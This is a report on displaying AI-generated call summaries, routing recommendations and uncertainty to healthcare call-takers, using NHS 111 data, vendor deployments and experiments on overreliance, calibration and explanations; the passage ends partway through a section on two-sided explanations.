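# Explaining AI-generated summaries and recommendations to healthcare call-takers

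## The call, the generated text and the person reading it

Hospitals, clinics, health insurers and public advice services run telephone lines for people seeking appointments, medicines and advice. The call-taker is the person who handles the call, licensed or not, and must work out what the caller needs and where the caller should go next. Software now does part of this work. A language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text) can condense a conversation or a patient's record into a few lines, called the generated summary. The same product often adds a routing recommendation, which is a suggestion of where the caller should go and how urgently.

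The summaries and recommendations are sometimes wrong. Here, an explanation is anything on the screen that helps the call-taker judge them, such as a quotation from the call or a warning that the software has not checked for symptoms. It has to be understandable within a few minutes, often to someone with no clinical training.

### Who answers, and what they may decide

England's NHS 111 is a free phone line for urgent problems that are not life-threatening. NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026) records 19,883,700 calls between April 2025 and March 2026, about 54,500 a day. A clinician assessed 45% of the calls that went through triage, the sorting of callers by urgency. In the other triaged calls, more than nine million, staff without a clinical licence handled the whole call, including the advice. Across all calls, 12% of the final recommendations were for an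 ambulance, 43% were to contact primary care such as a family doctor, and 9% were for self-care.

The decisions a call-taker may make depend on their role. In NHS England and Health Education England's *Career Framework and Competency Based Job Descriptions* (2018), the most junior role is the service advisor, who needs basic maths, English and computer skills. Service advisors give out information about services, ring selected patients back and take requests for repeat prescriptions, but they do not triage and may handle prescription calls only if the caller has no symptoms.

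Health advisors, one grade up, do triage by reading questions from a screen. NHS England's *How it works* gives the order in which the software, NHS Pathways, presents them. The first questions cover consciousness, breathing, choking, fits and serious conditions that callers tend to name outright, such as a heart attack. If none of the answers calls for an ambulance, a body map appears. The caller's worst symptom then determines the remaining questions, which run roughly from more to less urgent until the answers lead to a recommendation. When a caller has no single worst symptom, the health advisor should ask a clinician. Training takes ten weeks under the software's licence terms, according to a government answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces. *Risk work in NHS 111* (2017), an ethnographic study, describes these staff as a new type of health worker created by the software.

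Clinicians on the line have more freedom. They can take over a call, and under the software's instructions for use, NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a Class 1 medical device*, they must apply their own knowledge and not rely solely on its output. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, analysed 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber from 2014 to 2017. When a clinician took part in the call, 31% of callers were told they could look after the child at home, compared with 0.9% when only non-clinical staff handled it. Clinicians also sent fewer ambulances (2.4% of calls against 5.3%), and the children they sent to an emergency department were somewhat more likely to need admission. Nearly all the clinicians' callers had spoken to a health advisor first, so these differences do not precisely measure what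 a clinical licence adds. They are consistent, though, with non-clinical staff being unable to overrule a cautious script.

Other lines divide the work differently. Veterans Affairs' *Patient Response Center*, a page for US veterans, describes a line staffed by nurses and medical support assistants, where patients can book appointments or leave a message for their nurse. Callers can also ask about their condition, but questions about medication go to a separate pharmacy line. Health insurers employ care managers, often nurses or social workers, who follow members after a hospital stay or through a long illness. They assess needs and arrange support, while the member's doctors decide on treatment.

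### How long they have

NHS England's *NHS Pathways monthly triage data* (2026) reports a median time of 325 seconds from the start of triage to the end of care advice in February 2026. That figure combines 111 calls with 999 emergency calls. For 111 alone, the median was 342 seconds, a little under six minutes. NHS England's July figures were similar (320 seconds overall, 338 for 111). All the questions, answers and advice have to fit into that time, so a display that takes thirty seconds to read uses almost a tenth of it.

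Health advisors may also have little time between calls. NHS England's *Support for NHS 111 health advisor homeworking* reports that unfilled posts lead to advisors taking consecutive calls over long periods with hardly any rest. In the same guidance, NHS England asks the organisations that run the lines to set minimum productivity standards for people who work from home, and to audit them at least as closely as call-centre staff.

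Hospitals also track how long calls last. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that calls at UC San Diego Health averaged four minutes, and that Amazon's cloud business, which supplies software for the line, advertises that it saves about a minute per call.

The call-taker also has to read and talk at the same time. This takes skill, and experienced nurses have to do it too. The systematic review *Factors affecting communication during telephone triage in medical call centres* includes a 2015 study by Murdoch that used audio and video recordings to examine how nurses combine using the computer with talking to the caller.

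### Where generated text reaches them

Call-takers receive much of the new text when an automated voice system transfers a caller to them. Parlance, which sells voice systems to healthcare contact centres, has added a generated summary that staff receive when a call is transferred, Smart Customer Service reports. Amazon Connect Health can handle routine calls, such as bookings and prescription requests, by itself. It transfers urgent concerns, frustrated patients and anyone who asks for a human, and passes on the information it has gathered through a link to the Epic record system, according to Kayser. Staff therefore take a disproportionate share of the difficult calls, and they start from the software's account of what has happened so far.

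Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting Sage, an AI voice system from Ellipsis Health, in front of its nurse triage line. Sage collects details from callers and filters out requests that are not clinical. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that all eight of the institute's locations will get the system, after a pilot cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the share fell from 75% to 26%, with a projected saving of 7,200 staff hours a year.

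These figures measure calls and hours, not how often reports of symptoms went to the wrong place. Yesil, a physician, warns against assuming that fewer calls means safer care, and gives the example of a slight fever, which can be a sign of a life-threatening infection in a patient on chemotherapy. A patient could easily mention a fever while calling about an appointment, and much would then depend on whether the software treats the call as clinical.

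Some text appears only after the conversation ends. Sage also rings insurers' members to run health questionnaires, and Ellipsis Health (2026) advertises automated documentation and scoring of the answers. A care manager may then read a scored write-up of a conversation that no colleague heard. NHS England plans a national rollout in hospitals of tools that transcribe conversations and draft clinical summaries, starting with outpatient appointments (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*). Notes like these can last for years after the call, and whoever answers the patient's next call may read them as the record of what happened.

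Routing recommendations are spreading in the same way. TriageLogic (2026) sells an intake system that shows nurses how urgent each case is before they ring back, and a nurse finalises every case. *Reimagine Care Pitches a “Travel Desk” for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026) describes a company that uses AI to help route cancer patients' symptom calls to the right site and clinician, with oncology-trained nurses as part of the service. Catholic Health, on Long Island, is beginning to use a voice system for identity checks, triage and routing on lines that take about 600,000 calls a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times*. TriageLogic's and Reimagine Care's services both involve nurses, but the person reading a recommendation on a scheduling or prescription line may have no clinical training.

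### An invented call

In this invented example, a 58-year-old rings a clinic to ask for a repeat prescription, and an automated voice system answers. The caller also mentions a tight chest on the stairs, "probably a pulled muscle". The system transfers the call to a call-taker who has no clinical licence. The summary on the call-taker's screen reads "refill request; muscle strain", and beside it is a recommendation, with 94% confidence, to send the caller to the pharmacy queue.

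That summary looks right because both halves have some basis in the call. The caller did want a refill. "Muscle strain" was the caller's own guess, but the summary drops the "probably" and doesn't show whose guess it was. It also omits the chest tightness and the stairs. Chest tightness that comes on with effort is a textbook description of angina, which is pain from a heart that is short of blood. That makes it a red flag, meaning a symptom or statement that requires urgent clinical attention whatever else the caller says. Under the NHS job description, a service advisor would have to pass this call on as soon as the symptom came up. Here the caller mentioned it before the call-taker joined, and nothing on the screen shows that.

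Scripted triage is less prone to this mistake because it starts by asking about the dangerous possibilities, whatever the caller thinks the call is about. A summary tends to cover whatever the conversation was about, such as a prescription.

There are four kinds of explanation that a designer could put next to these outputs.

| Kind | What it gives the call-taker | In the invented call |
|---|---|---|
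| Source | The words behind a statement | A link from "muscle strain" to the caller's remark about the stairs |
| Reason | Why the software produced this output | "Pharmacy queue: caller asked for a refill" |
| Doubt | How likely the output is to be wrong, or which part is shaky | "94% confidence", or a mark showing that the cause is the caller's guess |
| Limits | What the software cannot do or did not check | "This system does not assess symptoms" |

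They would not help equally. The source link (a pointer from a statement in a summary to the words in the call or record that support it) would take the call-taker to the caller's mention of a tight chest, if the call-taker opened it. The reason in the table is accurate but would not help, because it repeats the misreading that caused the error. It is also a one-sided explanation, which gives reasons only for the output. A two-sided explanation would add the evidence against the pharmacy queue, here that the caller described a chest symptom. The statement of limits would give the call-taker grounds to ask about symptoms, but it would appear on every call, including the great majority where there is nothing to find.

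The usefulness of the 94% figure depends on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the system is well calibrated, about 94 of every 100 recommendations shown with this figure are correct, and the figure does not distinguish them from the six or so that are wrong.

### Relying on the output

Overreliance is following a wrong output, as when the call-taker accepts the recommendation and the caller joins the pharmacy queue. Underreliance is rejecting a correct output, as when a call-taker who has stopped trusting the system sends every prescription request to a nurse. This does little harm to any one of those callers, but refill requests fill the nurses' line and a caller with chest pain has to wait behind them. Appropriate reliance means following correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. A display can raise or lower trust without making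 reliance more appropriate.

Automation bias, the tendency to go along with an automated suggestion or to miss what the system did not flag, is one cause of overreliance. In the invented call, the call-taker might hear the caller mention the chest again and still press the button for the pharmacy, or might never think to ask about symptoms because the screen shows no warning. Overreliance can also come from a lack of information. A careful call-taker who has only "refill request; muscle strain" to go on might well make the same transfer, and telling that person to stay alert would change little. Experiments have measured how far incorrect outputs skew people's decisions, and it matters a good deal to a designer which of these two causes is responsible.

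A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the output, while a merely plausible one only sounds as if it does. For example, the screen might show the reason "routine refill, no urgent symptoms reported" when the software chose the pharmacy queue because the last three calls from this number had gone there. The stated reason is fluent and relevant, and a call-taker would probably find it reassuring. The true reason would have been more useful because even a call-taker with no medical knowledge could see that it is a poor one. Language models can easily write plausible reasons, but that doesn't show that the reasons are faithful.

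### A doctor at the same screen

Duke also has a summarising tool for doctors, called Scout, which is used under very different conditions. It summarises a patient's whole electronic record in one to three minutes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Duke Health’s answer to EHR information overload*. Every claim in the summary links to its source in the chart. Clinicians can use Scout only after training, and only for patients they are already treating. They use it for tasks such as preparing for a visit or for a tumour board, a meeting where specialists discuss cancer cases.

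A doctor who read "muscle strain" in the file of a 58-year-old on long-term medication would be able to check it. The doctor may know the patient, would probably want to know which muscle, and can open the chart without a caller waiting. The call-taker in the invented call may not know that tightness on the stairs matters more than tightness after lifting boxes, so even a link to the caller's exact words might not help unless something marks them as important. Some regulators also treat software for clinicians differently from software for everyone else. Meanwhile, the caller is waiting and wants a prescription. At its slowest, Scout takes three minutes to produce a summary, about half the length of a typical 111 triage. If the organisation sets a target for handling time, every check worsens the call-taker's own figures, while a wrong transfer to the pharmacy may never show up in them.

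## Recognising overconfident output and showing uncertainty

A call-taker with only a few seconds for checking has to choose which outputs to check. The wording of a summary is little help in choosing, because a wrong summary is usually as well written as a correct one.

### How a wrong output comes to look right

Callers hedge when they say they think the pain started on Tuesday, or that a sister reckons it's the new tablets. A summary has to be short, and hedges are the easiest words to drop because the sentence still reads well without them, as with the "probably" in the invented call. Dropping them makes a guess look like a finding. It is unclear how often commercial products do this. A buyer could get a rough answer for one product by counting how many of the callers' hedges in fifty transcripts also appear in the summaries.

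Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models present invented content in the same fluent, often confident language as fact. Readers can mistake this fluency for reliability. A colleague's handwritten note would often show where the writer was unsure, with a question mark or a gap, but generated text has marks like these only if somebody designs them in.

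Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge answers that came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was right, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a problem for designers, whose natural response to a doubtful summary is to have the software write a fuller one.

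A call-taker can question a doubtful statement such as "muscle strain", but a chest symptom left out of the summary leaves nothing on the screen to question. Confidence scores do not reveal omissions, because they apply only to the statements that are present. A summary can be dangerous even if every statement in it is true and well supported. Van Zyl (2026) reports in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that reviews of software that writes clinical notes have found omissions, statements attributed to the wrong person and subtle inventions, and that none of the products was consistently free of errors.

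### What a confidence figure promises

To check calibration, a tester collects past recommendations for which the right destination is known. The tester groups them by stated confidence, then compares each group's average confidence with the share of its recommendations that were right.

Software is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds its accuracy. Suppose a phone line's software labels 1,000 recommendations "95% sure" and 850 of them are right. Its stated confidence is ten percentage points higher than its accuracy, so a call-taker who takes the label at face value will expect about 50 errors when there are 150.

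The usual summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of recommendations, M is the number of groups and |B_m| is the size of group m. Conf and acc are the group's average confidence and its share of right answers. The formula averages the gap between them across the groups, ignoring its sign and giving larger groups more weight. If the software in the example also labels 500 recommendations "70% sure" and 350 of those are right, the second group has no gap. The ECE is then (1,000/1,500 × 0.10) + (500/1,500 × 0), or about 0.067.

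A low ECE can hide serious problems. It ignores the direction of the error, so an underconfident system can score the same as an overconfident one. On a phone line, underconfidence can send too many calls to nurses, while overconfidence can send people with chest pain to a pharmacy. ECE also averages over all kinds of call. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations with 95% confidence, and 40 of them concern chest symptoms. If it is right on only 20 of those 40 and on 95% of the rest, 932 recommendations are right overall. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then under two points, even though half the chest-symptom recommendations are wrong. Buyers should ask for separate calibration results for calls with red flags, and for the number of calls those results are based on.

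### Knowing which calls to check

A well-calibrated system can still fail to help a call-taker choose which calls to check. Suppose a system reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 calls and is right on 900 of them, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Because the scores are all the same, a call-taker with time to check 200 calls can't use them to decide which, and would catch about 20 of the 100 errors by picking at random.

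Another system might label 800 calls 97% and the other 200 calls 62%, with both labels accurate. It would also make 100 errors and have an ECE of zero, but 76 of the errors would be among the 200 calls with the lower label. A call-taker who checked those calls would catch 76 errors for the same effort.

These systems differ in discrimination, which is how well the confidence figure distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, the system that puts 90% on everything scores 0.5, and the one with two labels scores about 0.81.

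A system can also discriminate well with badly calibrated figures. If it gave every right recommendation 60% confidence and every wrong one 55%, its AUC would be 1. Its developer could correct the figures using past results. Correcting the figures cannot improve discrimination in a system that gives every call the same score, because the score contains no information about which recommendations are wrong. Discrimination is probably more important to ask about than calibration when a display is meant to direct a few seconds of checking.

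### What readers miss

Steyvers and colleagues measured both properties in language models and in the people reading their answers. The researchers took each model's confidence from the probabilities it computes as it generates text. On multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the chosen letter. On trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

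The 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the models' own confidence figures. Those who saw the models' ordinary explanations were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own confidence had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

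So the software's probabilities contained useful information about its errors that was missing from the text. This is mildly encouraging for designers, who may have something worth displaying. A routing recommendation resembles a multiple-choice question because the software picks from a fixed list of destinations, so a developer with access to the probabilities can read off a score in the same way. A summary is harder to score because each statement in it would need its own score.

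The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old, so their scores are weak evidence about a product bought today. More recent evidence is less direct, because it comes from a model judging learners' work rather than its own answers. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), GPT-4.1 estimated how likely learners were to get individual steps of a task right. Its estimates were too high by 0.33 on average when it had little context and by 0.47 when it had more, and they barely distinguished the steps learners got right from those they got wrong. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, with correlations of about 0.77, so a vendor's assurance that a confidence score is stable would do very little to show that it is accurate. Predicting learners' performance does resemble triage in that the software must predict something about a person from an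 incomplete record. A buyer needs both calibration and discrimination figures for the exact model in the product, measured on the line's own calls.

### When the advice is wrong

Experiments show that wrong output can mislead clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, includes a well-known experiment that predates the current generation of tools. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

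*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of written advice that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

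Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, but the flawed set had errors in only three. If the planted errors did not lower scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was nearer 28 points.

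These physicians had advantages that call-takers lack: medical degrees, training in this problem and more than twelve minutes per case, about twice as long as a typical 111 triage. Van Zyl also notes that automation bias is more common when people decide under time pressure.

Neither experiment compared wrong advice with no advice, so part of each drop comes from people missing correct advice rather than being misled. Sánchez says the field's evidence of harm comes from single or design-limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did measure how accurate people were without advice. Wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below that level. Correct recommendations multiplied the chance of a right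 decision by ten (presumably the odds, since a probability has little room to rise tenfold).

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether overreliance comes more from deference or from a lack of knowledge. Twenty radiology residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with the AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. In some versions, the estimate was wrong by a median of 41 percentage points.

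Bad estimates had little effect on senior residents' decisions. They recommended the right management in 90.7% of cases with a good estimate and 89.3% with a bad one. Among junior residents, who saw the same screen, the rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the case was cancer and the estimate was falsely reassuring, the juniors' rate fell from 92% to 48%. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating of trust in the wrong estimates was 1 among seniors and 3 among juniors.

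The study had only ten people in each group, but it suggests that lack of knowledge causes much of the problem. The physicians in Pakistan show that knowledge doesn't remove it. Call-takers without clinical training probably know much less than even the junior residents, so a display has to give them something they can use, because merely urging them to think harder is unlikely to do much.

### A number or a band

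A percentage is the most precise way to show uncertainty, but people often misread it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) note in *I'm Not Sure, But* that even experts misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty, while most people find verbal ones more intuitive. Percentages are especially confusing in triage because the output is itself about risk. The residents' figure was an estimate of the patient's risk of cancer, whereas a confidence score is an estimate of the software's chance of being right. A call-taker who sees "94%" beside "pharmacy queue" could easily read it as a 94% chance that nothing is wrong with the caller.

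A band shows uncertainty as one of a few levels, such as red, amber and green, instead of a number. The best direct evidence for showing uncertainty to clinicians comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which tested a number and a band together. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a numeric accuracy rating with a traffic light. The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

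The trial tested the note, the number and the colour together, so it can't show which of them helped. How the researchers produced the rating may matter as much as how it looked. They averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so the score did not depend on ChatGPT rating its own output. A phone line could do something similar, but it would have to run more models on each call. The checking models would have to read the full transcript. If they read only the summary, they could all agree on "pharmacy queue" without detecting that the summary had left out the mention of the chest.

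Steyvers and colleagues used two thresholds to put a model's confidence into words: "I am not sure" for scores below the lower threshold, "I am somewhat sure" for scores between the two, and "I am sure" for scores above the higher one. They reanalysed responses they had already collected, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers.

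However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They could see that the model was probably wrong but didn't know the right answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

A service advisor who sees an amber light beside "pharmacy queue" would be in much the same position. How useful a band is therefore depends on the action that goes with it. "Amber: ask about chest pain, breathing and fainting before transferring" and "Red: pass to a nurse" both tell the call-taker what to do. Bands have one practical advantage over percentages here, since few organisations would write separate instructions for 71% and 74%.

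### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim and colleagues tested hedged wording with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult other sources. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. In the second, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and in the third, half opened with a general one ("It's not clear, but...").

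First-person hedging raised the share of correct final answers from 64% to 73%. The general form raised it to 68%, a difference small enough to be chance. In a further, exploratory analysis, the researchers separated the questions the system got right from those it got wrong:

| Group | System wrong: people right without a hedge | System wrong: people right with a hedge | System right: people right without a hedge | System right: people right with a hedge |
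|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 44% | 52% | 92% | 89% |
| General form | 33% | 48% | 95% | 83% |

The right-hand half of the table shows the downside of hedging. When the system's answer was correct, a hedge in the general wording led about 12 more people in every hundred to answer wrongly, compared with only three more for the first-person wording. When the system's answer was wrong, about half of the participants still gave the wrong answer even when they saw a hedge.

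People also spent about 23 seconds longer on an answer with a general hedge than on one without a hedge. The first-person hedge added about 11 seconds, but that difference could be due to chance. On a call of under six minutes, 23 seconds is a long time to spend on one line of text.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was wrong. Any benefit came from making people more careful or sending them to other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. A call-taker with a caller waiting can't stop to search. But hedges that appeared mainly on wrong answers should work better than random ones and lead people to reject less good advice. The first-person group also became less willing to use the system, which may be a problem on a line where staff already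 distrust the software.

### Highlighted words and standing warnings

Highlighting is meant to show which parts of an output are uncertain. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared it with two alternatives in an experiment with 400 people recruited online. Participants answered two hard logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was deliberately a mix of good and bad, and answered again.

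One version added a standing disclaimer, asking readers to verify the advice because the model might lack the full context. Another highlighted uncertain words. A third gave the reasoning but left the answer unstated, so that people had to work it out. The results for the logic questions count only the cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

| Version of the advice | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Time spent on the advice |
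|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | Baseline |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% | Close to baseline |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | Longer |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | Longest |

Highlighting clearly reduced overreliance. It also seems to have led people to reject good advice more often, although this could be due to chance. People rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. In effect, highlighting made them warier of all the advice, good or bad, which is little benefit for the extra reading time.

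The way the software chose which words to highlight may be partly to blame. It marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger red below about 37%. But a word can have a low probability because another word would fit equally well, even when the fact is not in doubt. In the invented call, the model might split the probability between "strain" and "pull". The software would then highlight a harmless choice of noun and leave the real mistake, treating the caller's guess as a cause, unmarked. Highlighting statements that the transcript presents as guesses would be more useful to a call-taker, but that is a different technique, which this experiment didn't test.

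The plain disclaimer did surprisingly well on the logic questions. It was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and it added almost no time. But no version improved that balance on the jars, so the results don't establish that a sentence at the bottom of the screen is enough. Each participant also saw the disclaimer only four times. A call-taker could see it that often in half an hour, and Bo and colleagues warn that people learn to ignore a warning that never changes.

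They also found that, on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had judged it correctly. This is relevant to training because many people who misjudge advice would presumably still answer yes to a pop-up that asks "Are you sure?"

### Showing nothing

The software can also withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. Giving advice without stating the answer does this only partly, and it slows people down. In the jar task, Bo and colleagues found that it nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the original question. The group without AI in the experiment by Kim and colleagues provides better evidence on withholding the output altogether. That group got 74% of answers right, against 64% for people who saw plain AI answers, and took about 34 seconds less per question.

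The system in that experiment was wrong half the time, an error rate no phone line would accept, but the results give a rough idea of when an output is worth showing. Seeing the system's answer raised people's accuracy from 78% to 88.5% when the answer was right, and lowered it from 65% to 33% when the answer was wrong. The loss is about three times the gain, so showing the answer would improve accuracy overall only if the system were right more than about three times in four.

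That break-even point treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake caused by wrong advice is ten times as bad as one that right advice would have prevented, as it might be when deciding whether a caller needs an ambulance, the same figures put the break-even at about 97%. The figures come from online volunteers who could search the web, and nearly everyone in the group without AI did. A call-taker's unaided accuracy might be much lower, which would make even a mediocre recommendation worth showing. To set a threshold, an organisation would need its own figures and confidence scores that are well calibrated near that threshold. Otherwise, recommendations scored at 97% but right only 85% of the time would still be shown.

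Withholding also leaves the call-taker with a gap on the screen. Without an instruction to ask a short set of red-flag questions or transfer the caller to a nurse, for example, they will probably rely on the summary. In the invented call, the summary would still read "refill request; muscle strain".

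## Deciding whether to explain: experiments on reliance

An organisation that shows call-takers a recommendation must also decide whether to show a reason for it. An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions while making dangerous mistakes more common, so comparing the number of correct decisions with and without the explanation is not enough.

### One score, two rates

Suppose a line has only two destinations, so that anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation automatically picks the right one. A call-taker then decides correctly either by following a right output or by rejecting a wrong one. The share of correct decisions is the joint accuracy of the call-taker and the software:

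$$\text{joint accuracy} = p f + (1-p)\, r$$

Here p is the share of outputs that are right, f is the rate at which call-takers follow right outputs, and r is the rate at which they reject wrong ones.

In an invented example, software is right on 900 of 1,000 calls. Adding an explanation raises f from 85% to 93% and lowers r from 40% to 25%.

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
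| Right outputs followed (of 900) | 765 | 837 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 100) | 40 | 25 |
| Joint accuracy | 80.5% | 86.2% |
| Wrong outputs followed | 60 | 75 |

Joint accuracy rises by almost six points because call-takers reject 72 fewer right recommendations, but they also follow 15 more wrong ones, sending those callers to the wrong place. A pilot that reported only joint accuracy would look like a success. The change is worthwhile only if following a wrong recommendation is less than 4.8 times (72 ÷ 15) as bad as rejecting a right one. The true ratio is surely much higher when a wrong recommendation can send a caller with chest pain to a pharmacy.

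A call-taker who followed every output would score 90%, higher than either column, but would catch no errors. With two options, making people follow right and wrong outputs more often by the same amount raises joint accuracy, provided the software is right more than half the time. This gain increases with the software's accuracy.

A more useful measure is the gap between how often people follow correct outputs and how often they follow incorrect ones, which this report calls discernment. In the example, it shrinks from 25 points (85 minus 60) to 18 (93 minus 75). With the explanation, call-takers followed both good and bad recommendations more often and were worse at telling them apart.

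The formula gives the best case, because real lines have more than two destinations and a call-taker who rejects "pharmacy queue" still has to choose among the others.

### Explanations that mostly persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations didn't improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Earlier studies had found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. We would expect this if explanations simply make people accept the AI's advice more often.

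*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues reached much the same result, finding that AI assistance improved performance and explanations had no additional effect.

Those explanations were mostly lists of influential factors or highlighted words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested fluent paragraphs written by language models. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions, either about whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

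The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the bare prediction. The mildly persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version had a smaller one, perhaps because people found its exaggerated language unconvincing. In an unplanned analysis, the rate at which people followed the AI rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. This is weaker evidence than the main result, but it would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve accuracy.

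These participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but call-takers seldom find out, so they have less chance to notice when a convincing reason has misled them. The extremely persuasive text also slowed decisions, even though timing began only once all the text was on the screen.

Mishra and colleagues' own experiment looks more favourable at first. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. Adding a written explanation raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.33).

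The gain came from people following correct advice more often, with the rate rising from 69.9% to 74.6%. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% of the time compared with 40.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

They also tested a display that gave the AI's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical details. With this display, people followed right advice more often, by about five percentage points, but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% of the time, down from 41.9%). All of the change came from listings where the two verdicts agreed, for which rejection of wrong advice fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the advice was right 75% of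 the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

People who saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations scored highest, at 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the advice. Someone who accepted the advice every time would have scored 75%.

The result on agreement is worrying for anyone who puts a generated summary next to a routing recommendation. In the invented call, the summary ("refill request; muscle strain") and the recommendation ("pharmacy queue") agree because the same software misread the conversation. A call-taker may see them as two separate findings that support the same conclusion.

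### Arguments on both sides

A two-sided explanation might persuade less. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with people who could follow an explanation but couldn't work out the answer, much like a call-taker without clinical training. They recruited high-school graduates, 25 for each version of the display. Each participant judged an AI's answers to eight hard entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Four of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

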